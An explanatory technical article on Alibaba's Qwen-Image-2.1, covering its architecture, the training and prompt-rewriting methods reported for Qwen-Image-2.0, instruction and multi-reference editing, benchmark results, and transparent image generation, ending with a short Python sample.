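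Unsloth estimates that a heavily compressed copy of 2.1 can generate a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image on a graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. At launch, however, Unsloth's software supported only generation from text, where the cache is small, so the estimate doesn't show how much memory editing needs.

The scheme may also reduce image quality. In a bidirectional model, the context can change as the picture forms. If the prompt asks for two candles and one has already appeared, the vectors for "two candles" can be updated to reflect this and can then influence the rest of the picture. In 2.1 those vectors are fixed, so the output tokens can get information about which candles have appeared only from each other. The same stored context also has to work at every noise level.

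The order of the context could also matter. If the images come before the instruction, the model processes them without access to it. Given "take only the jacket from the first picture", the model can't focus on the jacket while processing that picture, so it has to retain information about the whole picture, and the output tokens have to select the jacket. Swapping two reference images might also change the result, because later images can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse.

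The loss is probably small. The output tokens can attend to the context in all 32 layers, with different queries in each, and a model trained with the mask can learn to store the information they will need. The text vectors lose little from causal masking because they come from a language model that already processes text from left to right. Measuring the loss would require comparing two generators with the same size, data and training, one with the mask and one without.

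## Training and prompt rewriting

Almost nothing is confirmed about how Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.1, including the amount of data, the number of training steps and any use of reinforcement learning. TechNode's summary of the announcement lists features and mentions Qwen's aim of balancing image quality, efficiency and cost, but doesn't cover training.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes how Alibaba trained 2.0, from data filtering to reinforcement learning. Alibaba may have reused much of this process for 2.1, which came out four months after the report. But it must have changed some parts, because 2.1 makes transparent images and the report doesn't mention any in 2.0's training data.

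### Three phases of training

In each training step, 2.0's generator predicts the direction from picture to noise for a large batch of examples, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error. (These steps are unrelated to the denoising steps that make a picture.) Alibaba divided the training into three phases:

| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
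| Training steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | about 10,000 |
| Picture size in pixels | 256 and 512 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 |
| Examples per step | 32,000 and 16,000 | 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 | 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 |
| Share of editing examples | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. It falls from phase to phase so that later training refines the network without erasing what it learned earlier.

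By these figures, the generator went through between 11 and 22 billion examples in pre-training, counting repeats, and at most 160 million in fine-tuning.

Starting with small pictures saves a great deal of computation. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 64 times as many latent positions as one of 256 by 256, and attention has to compare about 4,100 times as many pairs. Small pictures are enough for the model to learn what a bicycle looks like or that a poster's title usually goes at the top, so Alibaba could teach such things with far more examples for the same amount of computation. Skin texture and small lettering are visible only at higher resolutions. Alibaba halves the number of examples per step each time the side length doubles, so a step at 2,048 pixels still covers eight times as many pixels as one at 256.

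Alibaba also introduces editing gradually. Training begins with only text-to-image examples at 256 pixels, and editing examples are added before the resolution rises to 512. Their share later rises to 30%, which the Qwen team says is meant to strengthen editing while keeping text-to-image quality high. There are probably two reasons for not starting at 30%. Editing examples are harder to obtain, since each needs before and after pictures and an instruction that connects them. They also teach the network less about drawing. If the instruction is to turn a blue hat red, the network can get most of the new picture right by copying the old one. Once it can draw, it has more to gain from learning which parts to change. Alibaba doesn't compare 30% with other shares, so a different mixture might work better.

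In all three phases, Alibaba withholds the condition, such as the caption, from one example in ten. This teaches the generator to make predictions for an empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance requires.

### Filtering and describing the pictures

Qwen-Image-2.0's training images include photographs, graphic design such as slides and posters, art, and synthetic images. Alibaba doesn't disclose the size of the collection or where it came from.

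Eight filters clean the text-to-image data before training. They remove broken files, duplicates, sexual or otherwise inappropriate images, and pictures that are too small, and they correct or discard pictures with the wrong orientation. An entropy filter removes images that contain abnormally little or abnormally much information, such as blank pages or static. Another filter uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, to discard poorly matched pairs. The last one removes captions that are too short or too long. When training reaches 1,024 pixels, Alibaba adds filters for image quality, visual appeal and compression damage. For fine-tuning, it applies stricter thresholds, and people select pictures by hand.

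Captions matter as much as pictures, because the generator can only learn to respond to details that the captions mention. If the caption of a slide is "a business presentation", the model gets no practice in connecting a requested sentence with its lettering. Alibaba therefore uses four kinds of caption:

- General captions describe objects, setting, spatial relations and any visible text, in several languages and at various lengths.
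- Text captions transcribe dense material such as slides and comics, along with its layout.
- Knowledge captions add background that is not visible in the picture, which could be the name of a building or the festival that a crowd is celebrating.
- Structured captions list the elements of a diagram and the relations between them, since a flowchart with twenty arrows is hard to describe in ordinary sentences.

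### Sorting failures by cause

After a round of training, Alibaba collects the model's failures from standard tests, targeted searches for bad results and user feedback. An automated system then assigns each failure a likely cause and a matching remedy. The Qwen team calls this loop a data flywheel.

Suppose 2.0 keeps drawing a bassoon as a clarinet. If the cause is missing knowledge, the system searches the training data for similar examples to check whether they are scarce. It then gathers prompts for new pictures, or source pictures and instructions if the failure was in editing. People review and filter this new material, the only manual step in the loop. If the model can draw a bassoon but the request was unclear, the system improves the prompt enhancer, the language model that rewrites requests. If it attributes a failure to insufficient reinforcement learning, it adjusts the rewards.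 The next round of training includes all these changes.

Sorting failures this way could prevent a lot of wasted effort, since more bassoon pictures won't help a model that already draws bassoons well. But this only works if the system finds the right cause, and Alibaba doesn't explain how it does this or say how often it is correct. The loop is meant to run continuously, so 2.1 may have benefited from failures collected with 2.0.

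### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training and fine-tuning teach the generator to imitate existing pictures. In the reinforcement learning that follows, 2.0 makes its own pictures, reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict which pictures people would prefer.

Alibaba uses three reward models for text-to-image generation. One scores aesthetics, including composition, lighting and texture. Another scores how well the image matches the prompt and penalises anything omitted, misread or contradicted. The third, for portraits, checks anatomy, facial proportions, skin and hair.

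For editing, one reward model scores whether the requested change was made, and another scores whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. Either would be easy to satisfy alone, because returning the source picture untouched would give perfect consistency, and redrawing the whole scene might carry out the instruction perfectly. Alibaba puts all the reward models on comparable scales and adjusts their weights during training so that the generator doesn't improve on one quality while getting worse on others.

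The training method is an adapted form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). "Policy" here means the generator's way of producing pictures. In the standard form of GRPO, the model makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, and each picture i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes pictures like the first two more likely and pictures like the last two less so.

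Comparing pictures within a group accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. A score of 0.5 might be excellent for a street with ten legible shop signs but poor for an apple on a table. GRPO also doesn't need the extra network that some other methods train to estimate the expected reward.

Classifier-free guidance complicates this because it adds a second prediction made with an empty prompt. Some earlier methods use guidance both when making the pictures and when updating the network, and others don't use it at all. Alibaba uses it to make the candidate pictures but excludes the empty-prompt prediction from the policy objective, the quantity that training optimizes.

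The candidates are therefore better, which makes their scores more reliable, and Alibaba doesn't have to optimise a second prediction. The disadvantage is that training adjusts only the prompt's prediction, based on pictures made with both predictions. Alibaba doesn't test its compromise against either alternative.

The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is a set of selected before-and-after image pairs, including portraits, landscapes and posters. The Qwen team reports consistent improvements in the texture and realism of generated pictures and in the consistency of edits. But it doesn't report how often people preferred the later version, or any ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to measure its effect. Readers therefore can't tell how much of 2.0's quality comes from reinforcement learning, or whether all five reward models are useful.

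Alibaba also distilled 2.0 into a version that needs fewer denoising steps.

### How Alibaba built the prompt enhancer

People often type short requests such as "poster for a jazz night", which leave the wording, layout, colours and style open. The generator works better when the prompt specifies these details, so the prompt enhancer for Qwen-Image-2.0 rewrites the request to include them before the generator starts.

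Training an enhancer requires many pairs of short and detailed prompts. Alibaba makes them by working backwards from detailed captions. A language model sorts each caption into one of four categories: general, portrait, text or complex text. The program then randomly picks several ways to degrade that type of caption, such as making it more colloquial or removing descriptions of the lighting, texture, layout or background.

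For example, a caption might describe an old fisherman in a yellow raincoat mending a net on a pier at dawn, with soft light from the left and a blurred harbour behind him. Degradation might reduce this to "old fisherman fixing a net". Because the program records what it removed, it can also produce a chain of reasoning that leads back to the full caption by choosing a place, then a time of day, then the light and the clothing. Each training example consists of the short prompt, this reasoning and the detailed caption.

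The source picture already supplies most of the detail for an edit, so a multimodal language model summarises long descriptions in editing prompts into concise instructions, without random degradation. Adding an unrequested detail, such as a sunset, to the prompt "remove the lamp post" would spoil the edit.

The enhancer starts as Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and first learns to reproduce the reasoning and the detailed captions. But thousands of captions could be shortened to the same prompt, such as "old fisherman fixing a net", and the original caption is not necessarily the one that gives the best picture. Alibaba therefore adds a round of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The enhancer writes several versions of a prompt, and a frozen image generator draws each of them. A multimodal language model scores the pictures for visual consistency and aesthetics,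 and fixed rules check the text. The enhancer learns from this which wording works well with that generator.

Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* has the same two stages and also keeps the image model frozen while training the rewriter. Its reward model, AlignEvaluator, scores how well each picture matches the prompt.

Alibaba again shows only example pictures as evidence. An enhancer may help most with requests like two of those shown, one for an ink painting with the complete text of the classical poem 黄鹤楼 ("Yellow Crane Tower") and one for a partly filled four-by-four sudoku grid. A language model can supply the poem's words or work out consistent digits, so the generator only has to draw them.

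Rewriting also takes some decisions away from the user. The enhancer may put the fisherman on a pier at dawn when the user imagined him in a boat at noon. Rewriting can also make results harder to reproduce, since the same request and seed can give a different picture if the rewritten prompt changes.

### Prompt rewriting in Qwen-Image-2.1

People can run 2.1 without a prompt enhancer, and Unsloth does not list one among the necessary components. Sample code on Qwen's page for the Turbo version passes a short prompt about an astronaut in a jungle directly to the model.

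It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba supplies or recommends a prompt enhancer for 2.1, or whether its paid service rewrites prompts automatically. If the service does, the same prompt could give noticeably different results there than on a home computer. Benchmark scores with and without rewriting wouldn't be directly comparable.

Qwen's sample code for the first Qwen-Image includes a much simpler aid. It has a stock phrase for English prompts, "Ultra HD, 4K, cinematic composition", and a similar one for Chinese prompts. These phrases may affect the style, but they can't supply a missing layout or the words of a poem.

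Users of 2.1 can also ask any chatbot to expand their prompts, although, unlike 2.0's enhancer, it won't have been trained using the generator's pictures. 2.0's enhancer might also suit 2.1 less well, because it was trained with a different generator. It would be large for home use too, since a 9-billion-parameter language model takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for the image generator. In principle, a program could save that space by also using the text encoder, Qwen3-VL, to rewrite prompts, since models in that family can generate text.

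## Editing with instructions, marks and up to ten reference images

To edit with Qwen-Image-2.1, a user supplies at least one picture and a written instruction. The user can also mark the area to change, and can supply up to ten pictures in all. The output is always a complete new picture.

### Plain instructions

The simplest edit takes one picture and one sentence. Given a photo of a café and the instruction "replace the chalkboard with a neon sign", the model should return the same café with a neon sign in it. The model has to find the chalkboard and invent the wall behind it without further guidance from the user.

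In its notes on Qwen-Image-Edit, its August 2025 editing model, Qwen distinguishes appearance editing from semantic editing. Appearance editing adds, removes or alters something and should leave every other region unchanged. Qwen's examples include removing stray hairs, turning one letter "n" blue and adding a signboard, which the model drew with a matching reflection. Semantic editing may change nearly every pixel as long as the subject stays recognisable. Examples are redrawing a portrait in another style and turning an object by 180 degrees, where the model has to generate the back of the object because the photo doesn't show it.

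Qwen found that the 2025 model's edits could become unstable unless the instructions were rewritten first, and it strongly recommended doing so. Whether 2.1 has the same weakness is unconfirmed.

### Marking the area to change

Qwen-Image-2.1 lets users circle an area, paint over it or supply a separate mask, 杨 reported, because areas can be hard to identify in words. A description such as "the third window from the left on the second floor" is easy to get wrong, and some areas, such as a patch of bare wall, have no name.

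A circle or brush stroke drawn on the picture becomes part of the input image, so the model has to treat it as an instruction and leave it out of the result. A mask is usually a separate black-and-white image of the same size, with white where changes are allowed. It doesn't hide any of the original picture and can follow an outline exactly.

Qwen demonstrated editing with marks by using Qwen-Image-Edit to correct a generated copy of the *Lantingji Xu*, a famous piece of Chinese calligraphy, in which several characters were wrong. The user drew boxes around them and asked for corrections. The model first drew the lower right part of the rare character 稽 as 日 instead of 旨. It corrected this when the user boxed only that part and asked for the replacement. After several such rounds, the whole text was correct.

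A mask can serve as guidance or as a hard limit. If it is only guidance, the model may still alter things outside it. To impose a hard limit, software combines the edited picture with the source:

result = M·edited + (1 − M)·source

M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, so every pixel outside comes straight from the original. But many edits also affect areas outside the mask. With a mask around the signboard alone, this formula would discard any change to the reflection. Which approach 2.1 takes is unconfirmed, but users can apply the formula themselves in any photo editor with layers.

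### Combining several references

The model can also combine several pictures into one scene, with the user describing what to take from each. It has to adapt the objects to the scene rather than just paste them in. For example, a sofa photographed from the front in daylight needs a new angle and new shadows to fit a room seen from the corner at night.

The prompt also has to identify each reference picture, either by position ("the lamp from the third picture") or by content ("the brass lamp"). A description is enough if only one picture contains a lamp. Six portraits of people in dark suits are easier to tell apart by number, if the software keeps the user's order and the model has learned to count the pictures. Alibaba's recommended wording for 2.1 is unconfirmed.

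Alibaba has published three demonstrations of 2.1 working from several pictures:

- It combines six portraits into a group photograph.
- It uses five inputs for a virtual try-on, which shows a person wearing clothes from other pictures.
- It places ten furnishings in a room.

For the group photograph, the model has to keep six faces distinct. For the try-on, it has to make the fabric follow the body without losing its pattern, and for the room, it has to include all ten objects at believable sizes. Alibaba selected all three examples, so they are evidence that the model can do such tasks, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

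Ten references would be a large increase over Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which worked best with up to three. Qwen trained that model on joined images and listed pairings such as two people, a person and a product, or a person and a scene. Qwen claimed that the model's successor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, could merge separate portraits and handled group photos better, according to The Decoder's *Qwen updates image editing model with better character consistency*.

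### Why edits go wrong

An edit has to make the change the user requested and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with a separate reward model for each of these requirements.

These two demands conflict because an instruction rarely specifies where the change should end. If the user asks for a glass table instead of a wooden one, the floor should become visible through it and the shadow should get lighter. A model that changes too little might keep the old shadow, which would look wrong, while one that changes too much might redraw the floor and even the chairs. "Make it evening" is harder, since almost every pixel should change but the wording on a street sign should stay the same. A simple comparison with the source can't show whether such an edit is good.

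**Identity drift** is the gradual loss of a particular face's or product's likeness. People notice tiny differences in faces, so a slightly wider gap between the eyes can make an otherwise excellent portrait look like someone else. The problem gets worse over a series of edits because each edit starts with the previous one's mistakes. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0, whose pictures lost structure and detail from one instruction to the next. Users can limit the damage by returning to the original photo and asking for all the changes at once.

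According to 杨, Alibaba says Qwen-Image-2.1 preserves facial identity better in portraits and is meant to keep the text, texture and shape of products. 杨 gives no measurements.

**Pixel shift** means that the whole picture moves or changes scale slightly. Resizing can cause it. If software enlarges a photo from 1,080 to 1,088 pixels high to make the height divisible by 32, as Unsloth recommends, a line at the bottom edge ends up 8 pixels lower. The generator can also shift the picture when it redraws the scene. The shift is hard to notice in a single picture, but if the user lays the edit over the original with a mask, as in the formula above, lines that cross the mask's edge no longer meet.

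**Confusion between references** can give one guest in a group photograph another's nose or jacket. The output's tokens draw on all the references through attention, so similar pictures compete for weight. Suppose a patch that should show one person's eye attends to one eye in each portrait, and the correct eye's attention score is 3 points higher than each of the others. With two portraits, the correct eye gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%, and the rest goes to the other person's eye. With six portraits, the correct eye gets e³/(e³ + 5), or 80%, and with ten it gets only 69%.

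A real model can use many layers to tell the items apart and can learn to produce larger differences in score, so these percentages don't predict its error rate. Judging by them, though, the similarity of the items seems to matter as much as their number. Ten furnishings may be easier to keep apart than six faces, although a model could more easily omit one of the ten.

### An outside test of edits that need reasoning

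The most detailed independent results for 2.1 come from Yang and colleagues, who tested 58 editing systems in October 2026. Their benchmark, RISEBench++, has 1,000 cases with instructions in both English and Chinese. In each case, the system has to work out what the new picture should look like before drawing it. The cases fall into six categories:

- **Temporal** cases ask for an earlier or later state, such as the scene ten seconds on.
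- **Causal** cases ask for the result of an action, such as adding a reagent to a solution.
- **Spatial** cases involve positions and viewpoints. One asks for two cats back to back.
- **Logical** cases include mazes, number puzzles and patterns to complete.
- **Counterfactual** cases ask for a world with different rules, or for the correction of an anomaly such as faulty anatomy.
- **Hybrid** cases chain three to five instructions. In one, the system moves a clock forward by an hour, turns the whole clock upside down and then turns the minute hand by 3,600 degrees, which is ten full circles and brings it back to where it was.

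AI judges score each result from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it carries out the instruction, including what the instruction only implies; whether unrelated parts stay the same; and whether the changed parts look plausible. For the first point, the judge also receives a description or picture of the correct answer. A case counts as solved only if the result gets a 5 on all three, so a gauge with the right new reading still fails if the model has also altered the dial.

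The table gives the percentage of cases solved with English instructions. The first three models are open-weight, and the others are closed.

| Cases | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (200) | 21.5 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 44.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Causal (200) | 25.5 | 24.5 | 37.5 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
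| Spatial (200) | 24.5 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 64.0 |
| Logical (200) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| Counterfactual (100) | 16.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Hybrid (100) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| **All (1,000)** | **16.3** | **17.1** | **23.0** | **30.3** | **50.8** | **56.6** |
| One input picture (922) | 15.0 | 16.9 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 51.3 | 56.9 |
| Several input pictures (78) | 32.1 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 32.1 | 44.9 | 52.6 |

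*The study lists Nano Banana 2.0 as Nano Banana 2.*

Qwen-Image-2.1 solved about a sixth of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the best of the 58 models, solved more than three times as many. So did the Google model that Alibaba says Qwen-Image-2.1 beats at generating images from text. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Image-3.0 solved 44.9%.

Among open-weight models, only HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct is clearly ahead of 2.1. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an editing specialist with a generator almost three times as large, leads by just eight cases out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. With Chinese instructions, 2.1 did better, solving 17.0% of cases compared with 13.8% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Merging generation and editing in a smaller network has therefore not hurt performance much on this kind of task.

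Qwen-Image-2.1 did best on everyday cause and effect, solving 42.5% of the cases. It solved only 15.0% of the causal cases that need specialist knowledge, such as physics or chemistry. It was better at correcting anomalies (26.7%) than at depicting a world with different rules (11.4%).

Qwen-Image-2.1 solved 18% of the cases in the other five categories. If each instruction in a chain succeeded independently at that rate, a chain of three would succeed 0.6% of the time, so zero out of a hundred hybrid cases is a likely result.

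Qwen-Image-2.1 scored higher on cases with several input pictures than on those with one, as did many small open-weight models. FLUX.2 Klein 4B, for example, solved 35.9% of the cases with several pictures and 8.7% of those with one. The cases with several pictures were probably easier for such models, so 2.1's higher score doesn't show that it edits better when it has more pictures. There are also only 78 of these cases, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for 2.1.

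### Reasoning or drawing?

A low score can mean that a model didn't work out the right answer or that it couldn't draw it. Yang and colleagues separated the two causes with an experiment on another open-weight model, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, which solved 12.9% of the cases by itself. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, work out the answer from the picture and write an explicit instruction for FLUX.2. This raised the score to 40.5% without any change to the image model. Adding tools for exact drawing and calculation raised it to 42.6%, and adding a second AI model to check the results and request corrections raised it to 48.0%.

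Something similar would probably help 2.1, although no test has confirmed this. A user can also do the reasoning and describe the result. "Make the candle half as tall, with melted wax around its base" leaves the model less to infer than "show this candle two hours later".

The experiment also suggests one reason Qwen-Image-2.0 scored almost twice as high as 2.1, even though their generators are the same size. The researchers ran closed models through the companies' own online services, and Alibaba's service may have used a language model to rewrite the instructions for 2.0. The downloadable 2.1 may not have had that help. But the two models tied on cases with several input pictures, where rewriting should also have helped, so 2.0 might be better at some of these tasks.

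The reliability of the scores depends on the AI judges. To check them, the researchers compared their scores with the average ratings that four people gave to 200 edits. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if people and judge put the edits in the same order, was 0.84 for carrying out the instruction, 0.61 for leaving the rest unchanged and 0.41 for plausibility. The judges were typically off by between a quarter and just over half a point, and a single 4 instead of a 5 turns a success into a failure. Such errors could explain differences of a point or two between models, but not large gaps such as that between 2.1 and Nano Banana 2.0.

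The test also leaves out most of what people use an editor for, such as changing a shirt's colour or removing a passer-by. These edits take little reasoning, and 2.1 may score far higher than 16.3% on them.

### Ordinary edits and larger numbers of references

*From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) covers more routine work, including local edits, portraits and product pictures. On basic local edits, Qwen-Image-3.0 beat Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on all five measures, but by at most 0.36 points, and most scores were around 4. On RISEBench++, 3.0 solved more than twice as many cases, so models that differ widely in reasoning can evidently be much closer on simple edits. A score for 2.1 is unconfirmed.

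Two other recent benchmarks focus on editing with several reference images. *VIF-Bench* (2026) combines the references with pictures that serve as instructions, for example to specify a layout, a pose or the direction of the wind. It also reports a problem with an older test, MultiRef, on which GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.848 while MultiRef's own correct answers scored only 0.771. MultiRef is therefore of little use for judging which of two good models is more faithful to its references.

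*MDMR-Bench* (2026) has 2,390 cases and breaks each result into a checklist of details that a judge can verify. Models were better at combining visible people and objects than at transferring a fine attribute, such as a texture, from one picture to another. By that measure, Alibaba's group photograph and furnished room are the easier kind of composition.

*MDMR-Bench* also plots ten models' scores against the number of input images, with separate curves for fidelity to the references and for how well the parts fit together. Whether 2.1 is one of the ten is unconfirmed. It accepts up to ten images but may not be able to use that many reliably, and no confirmed result measures how its performance changes as the number of references rises from one to ten.

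## Generating and editing transparent images

Qwen-Image-2.1 outputs transparent pictures as RGBA images, which have an alpha channel in addition to red, green and blue. The alpha channel gives each pixel's opacity, from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque).

### Why cut-outs have halos

To place an RGBA image over a background, software mixes two colours at every pixel:

C = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the foreground colour, B is the background colour, α is the opacity and C is the colour that appears on screen. The calculation is the same for red, green and blue, so one channel is enough for an example. Suppose a strand of hair with a brightness of 200 (out of 255) covers half of a pixel, so α is 0.5. Over a background of 100, the result is

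0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

Over white, which is 255, it is 227.5.

An ordinary photograph contains only the mixture, C. If someone cuts the hair out of the first picture and puts it on white, the pixel stays at 150 when it should be 227.5. Many such pixels form a dark halo around the head. Making the pixel half transparent raises it to 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 255 = 202.5, which is still 25 too dark because the 150 includes some of the old background.

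A clean cut-out has to remove the old background from the colour as well:

F = (C − (1 − α)B) / α = (150 − 50) / 0.5 = 200

The photograph doesn't record α or B at that pixel, so software has to estimate them. A colour pixel has three known values, but there are seven unknowns: three for the foreground, three for the background and one for the opacity. A value of 150 could also come from a solid grey object, or from a half-transparent foreground of 250 over a background of 50.

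Shadows have a similar problem. A shadow is effectively a black foreground with partial opacity. With α = 0.4, it darkens a table with a pixel value of 100 to 60, and white paper from 255 to 153. If a cut-out includes the shadow as opaque pixels with a value of 60, it keeps part of the old table's color, and if it omits the shadow, the object seems to float.

Glass is harder still, because most of its pixels show whatever is behind it. Even a perfect alpha channel can't fully describe glass. It stores one opacity per pixel for all three colours, so it can't make red glass let through only red light, and the compositing formula can't bend the background as a lens does.

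A model that generates F and α directly doesn't have to recover them from a blended image. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-Image-2, which gained transparent output a month before Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, according to IT之家's *OpenAI旗下GPT-Image-2模型现支持生成透明背景图像* (2026).

### Qwen-Image-Layered, the precursor

Alibaba produced an earlier, separate model for transparency, Qwen-Image-Layered, in December 2025. It splits a finished picture into a stack of RGBA layers, such as a background, a person and a headline. A user can then move, enlarge or recolour one layer without changing the others. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Qwen-Image-Layered* as a remedy for the unwanted changes that occur when an editing model redraws the whole picture.

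Applying the compositing formula repeatedly, from the bottom layer up, should restore the original:

Cᵢ = αᵢFᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)Cᵢ₋₁

For example, a solid background of 100 under a half-transparent layer of 200 gives 150. A black shadow layer with α = 0.2 on top reduces this to 120. The model has to recover all three layers from the 120. It also has to invent anything the upper layers hide, such as the wall behind a person.

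Older methods often remove the top layer, fill in the hole and repeat, so a mistake in one round affects the next. Qwen-Image-Layered generates all the layers together. Qwen's sample code sets the number of layers to four, and its demonstrations split one picture into either three or eight. Users can split any resulting layer again.

Each extra layer adds a lot of computation, because the autoencoder compresses layers separately and the generator uses as many tokens for each one as for a whole picture. At 640 by 640 pixels, the size Qwen recommends, each layer takes 1,600 tokens, so four layers and the source picture take 8,000, not counting the text.

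**The four-channel autoencoder.** Alibaba started with the autoencoder from the first Qwen-Image, which handles only red, green and blue. It added a fourth channel, alpha, to the encoder's first layer and the decoder's last layer. The new weights started at zero, and the decoder's new bias, a constant added to its output, started at 1. At first, therefore, the encoder ignored alpha and the decoder made every pixel opaque, so the autoencoder reconstructed ordinary pictures as well as before. Alibaba then trained it on both ordinary and transparent pictures, treating the ordinary ones as fully opaque.

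Only the autoencoder's outermost layers changed, so the latent stayed the same size and transparency added no tokens to a single picture. The source picture and the output image layers also share one autoencoder, so their latents have the same format.

**Training in stages.** Alibaba adapted the first Qwen-Image's generator in three stages:

1. For 500,000 steps, it learned to make ordinary and transparent pictures from text.
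2. For 400,000 steps, it learned to make several layers from text, along with the picture they form together.
3. For another 400,000 steps, it learned to split a source picture into layers.

Alibaba took the layers for the last two stages from Photoshop files, because existing collections were mostly synthetic or contained only simple designs. Some files had hundreds of layers, so Alibaba discarded those that made no difference to the final picture and merged those that didn't overlap. Because of this merging, the model may put unrelated objects from opposite corners into one layer.

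### What the Qwen-Image-Layered paper measured

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested layer splitting on Crello, a collection of graphic designs with known layers. They measured the colour error, weighted by the correct opacity, and the overlap between the predicted and correct alpha channels, which is 1 for a perfect match. They also tested their method with parts removed one after another. LayerD is the strongest older method in their comparison.

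| System | Colour error (lower is better) | Alpha overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerD | 0.0709 | 0.7520 |
| **Qwen-Image-Layered** | 0.0594 | 0.8705 |
| Without staged training | 0.1649 | 0.6504 |
| Also without the shared autoencoder | 0.1894 | 0.5844 |
| Also without layer positions | 0.2809 | 0.3725 |

A layer position is a number that identifies a token's layer. Without layer positions, tokens at the same row and column of different layers have identical positions, and the model can't distinguish the layers.

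Staged training lowered the colour error the most, and without it the model did worse than LayerD on both measures. The paper doesn't give the number of training steps for the reduced versions, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Because many designs can reasonably be split into layers in more than one way, the test also allows neighbouring layers to merge before scoring. With up to five merges, Qwen-Image-Layered's lead in colour error falls from 16% to 8%, so part of that lead came from dividing pictures in the same places as Crello's designers. Its alpha overlap is still higher, at 0.916 against 0.865.

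These scores may not apply to the downloadable model, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues trained their version further on Crello before testing it. Crello's designs differ from the Photoshop files in number of layers and use of partial transparency.

They tested the autoencoder separately on AIM-500, a set of pictures with known alpha channels, by placing the reconstructions on a solid colour. It reached a PSNR of 38.83 decibels, compared with 36.94 for the best version of AlphaVAE and 32.09 for the older LayerDiffuse. AlphaVAE's squared error was therefore about 1.5 times as large. The three are built on different image models, so the lead doesn't come only from the way Alibaba added the alpha channel. A solid background can also hide mistakes, because if the foreground and background have the same colour, any alpha value gives the same result.

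The evidence on editing consists of selected examples. In these, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 had trouble resizing and moving objects and shifted the picture slightly, while a person made the same edits by hand on layers from Qwen-Image-Layered.

### What Qwen-Image-2.1 adds

Qwen-Image-Layered can only split pictures into layers, so its users need a second model to generate the pictures and a third to edit a layer's contents. Qwen used Qwen-Image-Edit to demonstrate replacing a girl with a boy in one layer and rewriting the text in another. According to TechNode, the main model in 2.1 can both generate and edit transparent images.

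Users of 2.1 request transparency in the prompt. GPT-Image-2 has a separate API setting for it, and OpenAI advises users not to describe the background at all, as IT之家 reported. A request in the prompt is more convenient in a chat window but, unlike a setting, can be ambiguous. The model has to distinguish a request for a transparent background from a prompt like "a vase on a transparent shelf", which shouldn't produce one.

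The closest documented precedent for this feature is the first training stage of Qwen-Image-Layered, which taught a text-to-image generator to make single RGBA images. It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba trained 2.1 the same way.

Editing with transparency can involve several quite different tasks:

- **Changing a transparent picture.** If the user asks for a silver key instead of a brass one, the background should stay transparent. The software must pass the alpha channel to the model for this. If it first puts the key on white, the model may treat the white as part of the scene, and pale edges will be hard to separate from it.
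- **Changing text inside a layer.** Replacing "SALE" with "NEW" on a transparent label changes both colour and opacity. Where an old letter has no new one in its place, the pixels have to become transparent, or a ghost of the old word will remain.
- **Extracting a subject from an ordinary photograph.** The model has to estimate all seven unknowns at each pixel along the edge. It can use what it has learned about hair and glass to make a plausible guess, but it also redraws the subject, so a face may change.

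A user can keep the face in an extracted portrait unchanged by taking only the alpha channel from the model's output and applying it to the original photograph. This works well for solid areas. Along the hair, however, the original pixels still contain the old background, so the 202.5 from the example above returns. The method also requires that the model has not shifted the picture by even one pixel.

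TechNode reports editing of transparent images only in general terms, and how well 2.1 performs each of these tasks is unconfirmed.

### From prompt to PNG

The code below adapts Qwen's sample for the Turbo version, whose page includes transparent images among its demonstrations. It omits the graphics card settings and adds a prompt for a transparent image and a command to save it.

```
from diffusers import DiffusionPipeline

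pipe = DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo")
image = pipe("A brass key on a transparent background").images[0]
image.save("key.png")
```

The second line loads the model, the third runs it and takes the first image from the results, and the last writes the file. Unlike JPEG, PNG can store an alpha channel.

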